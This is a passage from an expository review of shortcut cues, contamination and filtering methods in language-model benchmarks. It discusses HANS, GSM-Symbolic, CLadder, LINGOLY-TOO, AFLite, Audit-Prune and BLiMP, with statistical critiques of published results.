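(Their table gives the last difference as 4.2, which doesn't match the accuracies it lists.) Bandel and colleagues conclude that larger models and longer training reduce reliance on the heuristic. The ordinary MultiNLI score barely reflects this change, with BERT-base going from 83.8% to 84.5% between one training pass and six.

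A small difference between the two halves does not mean that a model has learned the task. After six passes, BERT-base averaged 53% over both, up from 50% after one. It stopped using the heuristic but learned nothing much better. RoBERTa-large, at 96%, came close to solving this part of HANS.

Small models trained in the ordinary way still score very low on misleading items. A fine-tuned BERT in *UNMASK* (2026) scored 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the items for the three heuristics.

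Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, prompted eight chatbots with HANS items, without special training on MultiNLI. GPT-4 scored 97% on items where the lexical overlap heuristic gives the right answer and 100% on items where it misleads. On the constituent heuristic, the corresponding scores were 97% and 80% for GPT-4, and 96% and 0.8% for Meta's LLaMA2-Chat-13B, which performed much like BERT. The prompt also affected scores: LLaMA2-Chat-70B scored 67% and 41% on lexical overlap with instructions alone, but 100% and 4% when the prompt also included three solved examples from MultiNLI. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so its remaining gaps reveal little about current models.

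Every HANS item has complete word overlap, so HANS alone can't distinguish a model that relies on overlap from one that answers "entailment" to everything. LLaMA2-Chat-70B scored 58% on ordinary MultiNLI items with the same prompt that produced its HANS scores of 100% and 4%. A constant answer would score 33% on those MultiNLI items, which have three balanced labels, so the model was not simply repeating one label.

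A bias against "entailment" has the opposite effect. The solver chooses among three labels, and HANS counts both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment. A model that picked a label at random would score 33% where the heuristic works and 67% where it misleads, a difference of −33. On lexical overlap, Mistral-7B scored 54% and 96%, a difference of −42. The difference doesn't show how often such a model used the heuristic, because its bias toward "non-entailment" may outweigh the heuristic's effect.

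An overall score is even less informative. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 1B scores 52.3% on HANS, which is about what a model would score by always trusting the heuristic or by guessing at random.

### Alice's brothers and sisters

HANS has thirty templates, while *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) starts with one, called "Alice in Wonderland". Given how many brothers and sisters Alice has, the model must work out how many sisters her brother has. If she has 3 brothers and 2 sisters, the answer is 3, because Alice is a sister too.

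The template's slots took four pairs of numbers, none above 7, and each model answered each version at least 30 times. Since the wording is identical, a model that understands one version should solve them all. Most models rarely solved any. The best averages were 59% for GPT-4o, 51% for Claude 3 Opus and 48% for GPT-4, but accuracy varied widely between versions. GPT-4 solved one version nearly every time and another almost never.

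When asked simpler questions about the same family, the models could say how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. The question about the number of girls is an especially good control because it has the same answer as the original problem and takes the same addition. The differences between versions mostly disappeared on these simpler questions. The models could evidently read the sentence and do the sums, but didn't reliably work out that Alice is her brother's sister.

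Some versions might also be easier to get right by accident. A solver that wrongly adds one to the number of brothers will be correct whenever Alice has as many brothers as sisters. Nezhurina and colleagues found accidental right answers like this among the weaker models and marked them as wrong by hand. The better models usually reached their right answers through sound reasoning.

A template loses some of its value as a test once it is public. Nezhurina and colleagues released the problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out a month later, solved nearly every version, and also solved the problem when Bob replaced Alice. But it did badly on an unpublished variant that features both Alice and Bob. The researchers suspect that its training data included the problem. They reproduced the pattern by training Llama 3.1 8B on problems made from the template. Its scores on the original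 problem rose from near 0% to high levels, but it still failed on the variant.

The researchers tested newer models, which write out long reasoning before answering, on another variant, about male and female friends. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% on it, compared with 97% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and its accuracy still swung between versions of the problem. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% on this and harder variants, with only small swings, but the researchers couldn't rule out contamination for these two models. All these models date from early 2025 or before.

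These swings are strong evidence that a model can score high on benchmarks and still answer an easy question unreliably. They are weaker evidence of how common such failures are, because the study uses only a handful of related puzzles with four to six versions each. Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge this as a key limitation.

### GSM-Symbolic

In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made templates from 100 of GSM8K's school-level word problems by turning the names and numbers into slots. They generated 50 variants of each problem to create GSM-Symbolic, a set of 5,000 questions. The original questions were public and might have been in the models' training data, but the variants were new. All 25 models they tested tended to do worse on the variants than on the 100 originals. They concluded that the models lacked genuine logical reasoning and relied on patterns from their training.

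That conclusion spread widely, but a re-evaluation two years later weakened it. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the 25 models to see whether each model's drop was larger than chance would produce. All 20 were open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its score on 100 questions will typically be off by about 4 points ($\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/100} = 0.04$). The 50 variants of one problem also aren't independent, since a hard problem tends to stay hard with other numbers. Długosz and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty. The change in accuracy was significant at the 5% level for only 8 of the 20 models, before any correction for running 20 tests. Chance would produce one such result on average if no model's true accuracy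 had changed.

The other 12 models' scores may still have dropped a little, because a test based on 100 originals can easily miss a difference of two or three points. The original study's main argument was that nearly all the models' scores moved in the same direction. But the models all took the same questions, so anything that made the variants harder would have lowered their scores together.

A template fixes the wording of a question, but the numbers put into its slots can still make the question harder. Długosz and colleagues compared the whole distributions of numbers and found clearly larger ones in the variants, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly. They then added up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each question, so that a question containing 5, 20 and 300 gets 0.7 + 1.3 + 2.5 = 4.5. Once they took this sum into account,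 the drop in accuracy was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

They also changed the worked examples in the prompt. For five of the eight models, the drop was not statistically significant under any of the four alternative prompts. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, still showed a drop when it worked in ordinary language but not when it wrote a Python program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that it understood the problems but miscalculated. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which the researchers found no explanation other than patterns learned in training. All of the models tested were small and dated from 2024 or earlier. Nezhurina and colleagues had already pointed out that GPT-4o handles the variants well.

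Mirzadeh and colleagues found the largest drops on a separate set of questions, to which they had added a clause with an irrelevant detail. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. A rerun in March 2026 tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 945 new questions, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote because Apple had not released the originals. The models again showed a large drop on the full set. But another language model, GPT-5.5, judged only 117 of the 945 added clauses to be irrelevant, and on those questions the models lost between zero and two points, which is indistinguishable from no drop.

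A rejected clause might say that officials later counted some of a player's three-point baskets as two-pointers. A careful reader would probably adjust the total, but the adjusted total would be wrong according to the answer key. So the original drop may partly come from models using reasonable hints.

The audit isn't conclusive, though. GPT-5.5 is likely to call a clause relevant if the clause would mislead it, so the audit may have removed the items that language models get wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed only weakly with GPT-5.5 (a kappa of 0.32), but the drops that remained after its own audit were also indistinguishable from zero. Human auditors could settle how many of the clauses are really ambiguous.

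### Placeholders and pseudowords

In GSM-Symbolic, the new names and numbers are as ordinary as the ones they replace. Other researchers replace words with symbols or nonsense so that a model can't use what it knows about the original words.

CLadder is a set of about 10,000 yes/no questions about cause and effect. One question gives the probability that an alarm rings as 42% for people who don't drink coffee and 66% for people who do, and asks whether drinking coffee increases the chance. The answer, yes, follows from the numbers, but everyday ideas about coffee might also suggest an answer. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced words like "coffee" with placeholders like X1 and X2 and left the rest unchanged. They argue that a model that reasons from the probabilities should score the same on both versions.

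Five models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters averaged as follows, where guessing gives 50%:

| Type of question | Original words | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Observational (how likely is something?) | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| Interventional (what happens if someone changes something?) | 61.8% | 54.2% |
| Counterfactual (what would have happened otherwise?) | 56.0% | 53.4% |

Nine larger models, the biggest with about a trillion parameters, fell from 64.2% to 57.5% on the interventional questions.

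Accuracy didn't drop on observational questions, which Yu and Zhou regard as evidence that placeholders don't simply make everything harder. But the models were already guessing on those questions, so making the questions harder wouldn't have lowered accuracy. The drop is largest where the models were furthest above 50%, as it would be if placeholders made every question harder.

The pseudoword subset of CLadder has a similar problem. Its questions already use invented words, so placeholders should have no familiar associations to remove. The drop on its interventional questions was about zero, compared with 7.6 points on the ordinary questions. Yu and Zhou present this as a test that could have proved them wrong. However, one of the five models answered "no" to all of these questions, another answered "yes" to 92% of them, and the other three scored near chance, so a drop could hardly have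 appeared, whatever caused the drop on the ordinary questions.

The replacement also damages some questions. In the coffee item, the passage still says "drink coffee", but the question becomes "Will X2 coffee increase the chance of ringing X1?", so the solver has to work out that X2 means drinking. In another of the three examples that Yu and Zhou print, freckles are X3 in the passage but X2 in the question, and X2 had stood for a treatment. Yu and Zhou acknowledge that some phrases are slightly ungrammatical and argue that this can't explain most of the drop, but a mismatched label is worse than bad grammar because it changes what the question asks.

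Yu and Zhou found much larger drops on two other benchmarks, where they replaced every noun. The nine larger models fell from 91.6% to 62.0% on CRASS, which asks what would have happened in a changed situation, and from 81.1% to 63.0% on e-CARE, which tests everyday causal knowledge. But if "The vase fell on the floor" becomes "The X1 fell on the X2", even a perfect reasoner can't tell whether anything broke. Part of these drops therefore comes from removing information needed to answer the questions.

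In all these comparisons, the models had to reply with only the answer. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, dropped less, by 3 points on CLadder and about 15 on the other two, although about a fifth of its replies were unusable.

### Disguised languages

In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) took more care to keep their items solvable. They started with 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each problem lists words or phrases in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the student has to work out the rules and translate something new. A language model, however, may already know the language. Even when the researchers removed essential information from the problems, GPT-4o got 8% of the answers right, and it translated an English sentence directly into Welsh.

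The researchers disguised each language by consistently swapping its letters, following rules that experts wrote for each problem. Writing these rules takes expertise. In Turkish, for example, the suffix for "without" is *-siz*, *-suz*, *-süz* or *-sız*, depending on the last vowel of the word before it. Each form goes with a pair of vowels, such as *e* and *i*. Splitting these pairs would make the pattern much harder to find and might remove it, so the rules let whole pairs trade places but keep each pair together. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample of the disguised problems and confirmed that the same reasoning still solved them.

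The benchmark has 6,995 questions with answers, with up to six disguises per problem. The best models scored about 59% on the original problems and at most 48% on the disguised ones. GPT-5 had the highest score on the disguised problems, but it scored only 29% when questions were scored by its worst result across the disguises. Scores dropped by a similar amount on five problems from the 2025 competition that weren't yet online, so memorized answers can't be the whole explanation.

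### Familiar associations or strange strings?

Such a drop might mean that a model had been relying on what it had learned about the words, or only that unfamiliar strings are harder to process. An invented word, for instance, may break into tokens that the model has rarely seen together.

A crossed design could tell these explanations apart. It would need items where the familiar association leads to the right answer and items where it leads to a wrong one, with both kinds written in ordinary words and in invented words. In the dog-and-cat quiz, a multiple-choice item with four places could put the cat on the windowsill, as people expect, or in the bath.

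Suppose one model answers correctly from the story 60% of the time and otherwise picks the most likely place for a cat. With invented words, it guesses among four places the other 40% of the time, so it scores 60 + 40/4 = 70%. Suppose another model doesn't rely on associations with cats, but the invented words reduce its accuracy from 90% to 80%.

| | Cat in an expected place | Cat in an unexpected place |
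|---|---|---|
| Relies on associations, ordinary words | 100% | 60% |
| Relies on associations, invented words | 70% | 70% |
| Struggles with strange strings, ordinary words | 90% | 90% |
| Struggles with strange strings, invented words | 80% | 80% |

Invented words lower both models' accuracy when the cat is where people expect it, so a test with only such stories can't distinguish the models. When the cat is in the bath, invented words help the model that relies on associations and hurt the other.

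None of the published experiments discussed here uses this full design, but several cover part of it. Yu and Zhou broke down the score drop on CLadder by story topic. Scores fell 21 points on stories about vaccines and 12 on stories about smoking, but rose 9 on stories about water. X1 is equally strange in every story, so strangeness alone doesn't easily explain these differences. Still, these topics are the extremes of a long ranking, where differences always look large, and the ranking mixes questions whose familiar answer is right with those whose familiar answer is wrong.

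Khouja and colleagues randomly assigned 172 volunteers to an original or a disguised version of one of six fairly easy problems. Those who got the disguised version scored 5.7 points lower, probably because the text looked less familiar. On the same six problems, the models averaged 8.6 points lower on the disguised versions, but the reasoning models dropped only 5.8 points, about the same as people. It is unknown whether this also holds for the harder problems.

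They also tested the effect of tokens directly by making a multilingual model, Aya-23-35B, read the text one letter at a time. This did not improve its scores on the disguised problems. But the model scored below 9% in every condition, so the test could hardly have detected an effect.

On the harder problems, disguising the language lowered models' scores more when the language had more speakers. Scores fell by an average of 59 points on a Japanese problem and on a Finnish one. This pattern fits the idea that models had been using their knowledge of widely spoken languages. It also partly fits the tokenization explanation, because tokenizers suit languages that are common in training data, and the disguise removes that advantage too.

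Another approach is to replace familiar words with equally ordinary ones. Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, did this with two famous logic puzzles, in which a solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house, what they drink and which pet they own. They kept the logic of the clues but changed the categories, for example replacing drinks with hobbies. GPT-4o filled in the original "Einstein" puzzle almost perfectly, but did little better than random placement once all five categories had changed. Unfamiliar strings can't explain the drop, because the new words were everyday English.

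The puzzles and their solutions are widely available online, however, so GPT-4o had probably memorized the answer. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a model has memorized a particular puzzle. It is less informative about CLadder, where a model can use what it knows about coffee or vaccines without having seen the question before. DeepSeek-R1 did well until more than two categories had changed, and still beat random placement when the researchers replaced every item with another from the same category, such as yellow with azure.

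## Can cues be filtered out of an existing test set?

Writing matched pairs or templates takes time and means giving up questions that researchers have already checked. The alternative is to keep an existing test set and remove or rewrite the items whose wording reveals the answer. In the original dog-and-cat quiz, 40 of the 50 statements with "not" were false and 40 of the 50 without it were true. If the designer deletes 30 statements from each group of 40, ten true and ten false statements remain with "not", and the same number without it, so the "not" rule scores 50%. But this removes 60 of the 100 statements, and it works only because the designer already knew which word to look for.

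### AFLite and WinoGrande

AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", is an algorithm that removes items without anyone having to name the cue. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, developed it for their set of Winograd-style sentences. Crowd workers wrote about 77,000 of these in pairs, and about 53,000 passed a check by other workers. The researchers trained RoBERTa on 6,000 and set those aside. The trained model then turned each of the other 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The filter works on the embeddings:

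1. Train a linear classifier, which predicts the answer from a weighted sum of the numbers, on 10,000 randomly chosen sentences.
2. Have it predict the answers to all the other sentences.
3. Do this 64 times, with a new random choice each time.
4. Score each sentence by the share of its predictions that were right, and remove the 500 highest-scoring sentences, provided they score at least 75%.
5. Repeat with the remaining sentences until a round removes fewer than 500.

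AFLite left 12,282 sentences. In one pair it removed, a monkey loved the balls but ignored the blocks because he found them "exciting" or "dull". "Exciting" matches the tone of "loved" and "dull" matches "ignored", so a solver can choose correctly without knowing anything about monkeys. No single word gives the answer away, and a filter based on word counts barely changed the data. In a pair that AFLite kept, Robert woke up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, so "he" had less (or more) time to get ready for school.

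RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test, and people scored 94.0%. But the filter judges sentences one at a time, and about a third of the remaining questions had lost their twin, and with it the protection of a matched pair. If a rule ignores the changed word, the filter is more likely to delete the twin that the rule gets right. The rule then scores below 50% on the remaining questions, so doing the opposite would score above 50%.

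Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, used AFLite to cut SNLI's training set from 550,000 examples to 92,000. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. Its accuracy when it saw only the hypotheses fell from 72.0% to 48.5%. That is still well above the one in three expected by chance, so the filter weakened the best-known cue in SNLI without removing it. When the filter used embeddings from an older, weaker model, RoBERTa still scored 78.9% on the filtered data.

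Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may delete items that are simply easy. This is a weakness of the design. The embeddings represent the whole item, including the part that decides the answer, so a classifier may predict the answer because the item contains a cue or just because the item is clear.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered the test items of four datasets with each of 18 models in turn. Most models scored 80–90% on the unfiltered MultiNLI items, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking of the models depended on which model was used for filtering, and nearly every model dropped several places when it was used as the filter. On SNLI and MultiNLI, stronger filters also left more of the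 items on which the original annotators had disagreed. Those items may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled, and a leaderboard based on them would partly rank models by how they handle doubtful labels.

### Audit-Prune

Audit-Prune, the method that Namjoo and colleagues used to clean the two-option version of TruthfulQA, never sees the questions. It uses only their six features of an answer's wording, such as length and the number of negations, so it can't remove a pair because the question is easy to understand. It gives each pair of answers a score:

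$$b_i = \sum_{f} |\beta_f| \, |\Delta z_{i,f}| \, s_{i,f}$$

Here $\Delta z_{i,f}$ is the difference between the true and the false answer of pair $i$ on feature $f$, in standard deviations, and $\beta_f$ is the classifier's weight for that feature. The factor $s_{i,f}$ is 1 if the difference has the same sign as the average difference across the whole set, and 0 otherwise. True answers in TruthfulQA contain more negations on average, so a pair in which only the true answer starts with "No" gets a high score, while a pair in which the false answer has more negations scores 0 on that feature.

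The program removes the highest-scoring pair, refits the classifier, rescores the remaining pairs and repeats until the classifier's AUC falls to a chosen threshold, here 0.53. It then restores any removed pair whose return keeps the AUC at or below the threshold, which brought back 89 pairs. Refitting matters because the important cues change as pairs are removed. When pairs were instead removed in the order of their original scores, the AUC never fell below 0.583.

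Audit-Prune kept 476 of the 790 pairs and lowered the AUC from 0.715 to 0.528. Across 14 open models scored on both the full test and the smaller one, TruthfulQA-476, Spearman's ρ between the two rankings was 0.915, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Random subsets of 476 pairs averaged 0.961, and 8% of them fell below 0.915, so the cleaned test preserves the ranking less well than a typical random subset but within the range that random subsets produce. The largest of the 14 models has 14 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about frontier models.

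Filtering removed more questions from some topics than from others. TruthfulQA-476 keeps 14 of the 16 questions about misquotations, but only 6 of the 22 about superstitions and 1 of the 10 about politics. The true answer to a question about a superstition is often that nothing happens, and the word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. Removing that cue also removes much of a topic the test was supposed to cover.

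The main limit of Audit-Prune is that it removes only the cues its six features can detect. AFLite left an AUC of 0.603 at the same size, but the comparison favors Audit-Prune, which works by lowering that AUC. The small language model that learned to pick the true answers without the questions may well find other cues in the 476 pairs. Cleaning did help eight of the nine classifiers trained to tell true answers from false ones. They did better on the questions with reversed cues when they trained on the cleaned pairs, five of them by a statistically significant margin. But the classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B rose only from 27% to 45%, still below chance.

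### The Ukrainian judges' exam

A language model given the answer options without the question can detect far more than six features. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) used such a model to filter 11,990 four-option questions from the exam for candidates to Ukraine's appellate courts. The state commission that selects judges published the questions and official answers in July 2024.

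Simple tricks don't work well on this exam. Always choosing A scores 28.9%, and choosing the longest option scores 27.8%. Searching 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation for the wording of each option scores only 12.8%, so the correct options are not simply the ones copied from statutes. But Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, scored 38.3% with the question hidden.

Ovcharov showed Haiku the options of each of 11,990 questions in eight random orders. Haiku was right all eight times on 1,419 questions, compared with about 0.2 expected from random guessing (11,990 × 1/4⁸). He rejected every question that Haiku got right at least five times out of eight, which random guessing would do on 2.7% of questions, and nine more for which Haiku gave too few readable answers. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku's blind accuracy was 20.4%.

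The exam was clean by that measure, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, got 51.5% of the same 8,128 questions right without seeing them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32.0%.

The filter had found real leaks, since eleven of the twelve other models scored between 52% and 79% blind on a sample of 200 rejected questions. It missed others because a stronger model can recognize more. Similarly, HellaSwag was filtered against the models of 2019, and LLaMA-2 could later answer many of its questions from the options alone.

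Haiku's own 20.4% is below chance because the filter keeps questions on which Haiku prefers a wrong option. This also puts other models that share its preferences at a disadvantage. Ten of the twelve models agreed with Haiku's blind choice 42% to 53% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from independent choices. GPT-5.6 agreed only 35% of the time, and the filter hurt it less than it hurt any other model that was reading the options.

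### Separating position from content

A blind score above 25% isn't necessarily a leak. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on the 8,128 questions, but it answered A 92% of the time, and A is the key for 29% of them. To correct for such habits, Ovcharov multiplied how often a model picks each letter by how often that letter is the key, added the four products and subtracted the total from the model's score. The table includes three models that he tested in November 2026:

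| Model | Blind accuracy | Expected from position habit | Excess (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4% | 24.3% | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | 0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

He also ran an experiment that needs no such estimate. He took 400 of the remaining questions and asked each one four times, with the key at A, then B, then C, then D. Suppose that a model ignores what the options say and picks position $j$ with probability $q_j$. When the key is at $j$, it is right with probability $q_j$, so its four accuracies add up to

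$$q_A + q_B + q_C + q_D = 1$$

and their average is 25%, however lopsided its habit is. A program that always answers A, for example, scores 100% when the key is at A and 0% otherwise. If the average differs reliably from 25%, the model must be responding to the content of the options.

Sonnet 4.6 strongly favors the last option. Its accuracy was 12.2% when the correct answer was at A and 65.0% when it was at D. Its average across the four positions was 35.7%, above the 25% expected by chance, so it also responds to content. GPT-5.6 has almost no position bias and averaged 50.2%. Amazon's Nova Pro averaged 27.1%, which is indistinguishable from chance. Shuffling the options is the usual remedy for position bias, but it does not remove cues from their content.

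"Content" here includes style and knowledge of the law, and the method can't separate them. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct answer is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option is "perform various everyday transactions". Someone who knows Ukraine's Civil Code would recognize the first phrase without seeing the question. GPT-5.6 probably answers many of the questions this way, since it scores 95.8% on the remaining ones when it can read them. A high blind score may therefore reflect legal knowledge, though not the ability to apply the law to the question.

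Memorization could also explain the excess, because the questions have been public since 2024. Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked models to reproduce it, which they could hardly do from legal knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases. But it was no more accurate on those questions blind than on the rest, so memorization probably explains little of the excess.

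He recommends filtering with several models from different companies and accepting that fewer questions will remain. That would remove more leaks, but it would also remove more questions whose options a good lawyer would recognize. The filter would have to be rerun whenever a stronger model came out.

### Rewriting the wrong options

Designers can also keep every question and change its options. Ovcharov replaced the wrong options in 197 questions with correct answers to other questions in the same field of law, matched for type and length. Since every option now stated real law, sounding like real law should no longer have revealed the correct answer. Sonnet 4.6's accuracy without the question fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below chance, while its accuracy with the question fell only from 79.2% to 74.6%.

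The repair overcorrected because the key still differed from the other options, but in a new way. When Ovcharov chose replacements that resembled the question, they also resembled each other, so the key stood out. Choosing replacements that resembled the key reversed the cue instead of removing it. He found no selection rule that gave 25%.

He calls the 16.8% set as exploitable as the original because a solver could do the opposite of what Sonnet does, but with four options that is an overstatement. A solver that discarded Sonnet's choice and guessed among the other three would be right (1 − 0.168)/3 = 27.7% of the time, far less than the 38.6% Sonnet scored on the original. To do better, it would also need to know which of the three Sonnet found least plausible. The set is still biased, since it penalizes any model that shares Sonnet's preferences.

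The *MedQA-MM* audit of medical questions about images made smaller edits, using a language model to remove a single cue from the options while keeping the image and the correct answer. Making the options similar in length in 306 questions lowered models' accuracy by 6.6 points on average. Models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the unedited wrong options 2.9 points less often. This is consistent with models having relied on length, although the edits may also have made the wrong options more convincing.

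The same project then selected 1,000 questions for a cleaned test, partly based on how much they depended on the image. Models given only the options scored 12.3% on these, and models given all the text but no image scored 5.2%. Random guessing scores 20% on one of the three source datasets. As with Haiku and the judges' exam, selecting questions that models get wrong pushes the models' scores below chance.

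### Deleting the cue or deleting the item

Ovcharov contrasts his result with a study by Watson and colleagues of 33,158 claims before British employment tribunals. A model had to predict the outcome of each claim, but some of the text revealed it. When the researchers deleted that text from all the claims, the model's score barely fell, so the task could be done without the cues. Ovcharov argues that only this kind of repair leaves the measurement intact, because removing whole items that contain a cue changes the mix of items in the test.

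His argument holds where someone can identify the cue and remove it. In the dog-and-cat quiz, the designer could rewrite "The dog is not in the kitchen" as "The dog is in the garden" wherever the first statement is false, and keep all 100 items. But in the judges' exam, the revealing part of an option is often the legal statement itself, and deleting it would leave no option. Namjoo and colleagues also point out that rewriting, unlike deletion, requires someone to check that each new answer is still true or false, as the original was.

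Some exams avoid the problem through their format. LEXam, a benchmark built from Swiss law exams, has 1,655 four-option questions that list numbered statements and then offer options such as "i and iii". These options have no legal content, so they give no clue to the answer on their own. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 both scored 22.8% with the question hidden, compared with 64.2% and 80.8% with it visible.

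But that result is partly due to the method. In LEXam, hiding the question also hides the numbered statements, whereas in the judges' exam the legal statements are in the options and stay visible. When nothing is hidden, a model taking LEXam sees the statements and might pick out the ones that are good law without relying much on what the question asks. A fairer comparison would hide the question and leave the statements visible.

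### Balancing too little and too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that filtering can't succeed in general. They describe an arms race in which researchers filter out the patterns that current models can exploit, and larger models then find subtler ones. Within a year or two of release, the best score rose from 47% to 93% on HellaSwag and from 79% to 90% on WinoGrande.

They first argue that balancing single words isn't enough. Suppose a training set labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the answer. A model can still memorize the four word pairs, and it may take "not very good" for praise because it contains "very good".

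Word pairs can be balanced too, but balancing every combination leaves nothing to learn. In the four items built from "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog", only the combination of passage and statement determines the answer. Balancing the combinations would mean adding a copy of each item with the opposite answer, and then no reader could do better than guess.

Too much balancing also removes default assumptions they want models to learn, such as that people like gifts. But when the context is insufficient, they would rather let models decline to answer. They gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which leaves unclear whether the reviewer liked the movie. The classifier labeled the review positive with 99.99% confidence.

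Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that partial balancing can help, and Le Bras and colleagues provide some evidence that it does. RoBERTa trained on a filtered third of SNLI scored 94% on the HANS items where lexical overlap misleads, compared with 88% after training on all of SNLI and 57% after training on a random third. Training on the filtered third also improved results on the items for HANS's other two heuristics, but helped little on most of the other tests they tried.

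The argument about balancing too much applies best to filters like AFLite, which use the whole item. A filter given only the statement or only the options can't remove the relationship between the passage and the statement, but it can still remove questions answerable from common knowledge. If a reading test about cats loses every question that can be answered without the story, mostly questions about cats in unusual places will remain. That suits a test of reading, but not a test of whether a model knows where cats usually sit.

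## Which shortcuts survive when the wording is fixed?

The four items built from "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" defeat any solver that ignores word order, but not the program that only checks whether the passage and the statement are identical. A designer can stop that program from scoring 100% by adding an equal number of passages in the passive voice:

| Passage | Statement: "The dog chased the cat" | Statement: "The cat chased the dog" |
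|---|---|---|
| "The dog chased the cat" | True | False |
| "The cat chased the dog" | False | True |
| "The cat was chased by the dog" | True | False |
| "The dog was chased by the cat" | False | True |

The string-matching program now calls every statement about a passive passage false, which is right half the time, so its score falls to 75%. Another solver answers "true" if the passage and the statement mention the same animal first. It gets the four items with active passages right and the other four wrong, for 50%. But a solver that also reverses this answer when the passage contains "by" still scores 100%.

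Whether this rule is a shortcut depends on what the test is meant to measure. In these sentences "by" does mark the animal that did the chasing, so the rule is close to what an English speaker knows about the passive. But it fails on "The cat by the door chased the dog", which readers find easy. The rule is a crude form of the intended ability if the test is meant to measure whether a solver can tell who did what in short active and passive sentences, but a shortcut if the test is meant to measure understanding of English. A solver that uses the rule and one that understands English both score 100% on the eight items. Telling them apart takes a sentence on which they disagree, and the frame doesn't contain one.

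### Rules that fit one frame

The same problem affects BLiMP, the large set of English sentence pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019). Linguists wrote templates for 67 grammatical contrasts, and a program filled in each template with words from a vocabulary of over 3,000 to make 1,000 pairs, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". The sentences in a pair have the same length and differ in at most one vocabulary item. A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. On a sample of the pairs, the majority of 20 people agreed with the label 96.4% of the time, and individuals agreed 88.6%.

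GPT-2, the best model Warstadt and colleagues tested, scored 81.5%. A 5-gram model, of the kind Hu and colleagues used, scored 61.2%. Warstadt and colleagues concluded that local word patterns alone are probably not enough to solve the benchmark. That conclusion is fair for the average score, but some templates are much easier than others.

*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (Kodner, Payne and Heinz, 2023) examines the pairs on subject-verb agreement. In two-thirds of them, the subject is right next to the verb, as in "Most legislatures haven't disliked children." The rest have another noun in between, as in "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes." But in every pair the verb agrees with the leftmost noun, so a solver could score 100% with that rule alone, without any knowledge of sentence structure.

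Their criticism assumes that these pairs should test agreement over a distance. BLiMP describes the category more simply, as the rule that subjects and verbs agree in number, and compares pairs with and without an intervening noun. That comparison also helps show whether models used the leftmost-noun rule. When the intervening noun differed in number from the subject, GPT-2 scored 22 points lower, an LSTM (an older type of neural network) 20 points lower, and a third neural model 5 points lower. A model that always followed the leftmost noun would have lost nothing, so at least two of the three models weren't using this shortcut consistently, although it was available.

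In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) wrote a simple rule for each BLiMP template, based on cues such as word position. The rules averaged 84.35%, more than GPT-2, and solved 14 of the 67 templates perfectly. On Zorro, a similar test with a vocabulary suited to models trained on speech to children, they averaged 93.97%. One Zorro template can be solved by picking the sentence whose third-last word is "the".

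The people who wrote these rules could see the answers, which a language model can't, and nothing in ordinary text would teach a model to prefer "the" in third-last place. The same researchers' 5-gram results are more worrying, because a 5-gram model learns only from text. They trained two 5-gram models, one on words and one on parts of speech, using the same speech to children that was used to train BabyBERTa, a small neural model. At least one of them beat BabyBERTa on 11 of Zorro's 23 templates and on about a third of BLiMP's.

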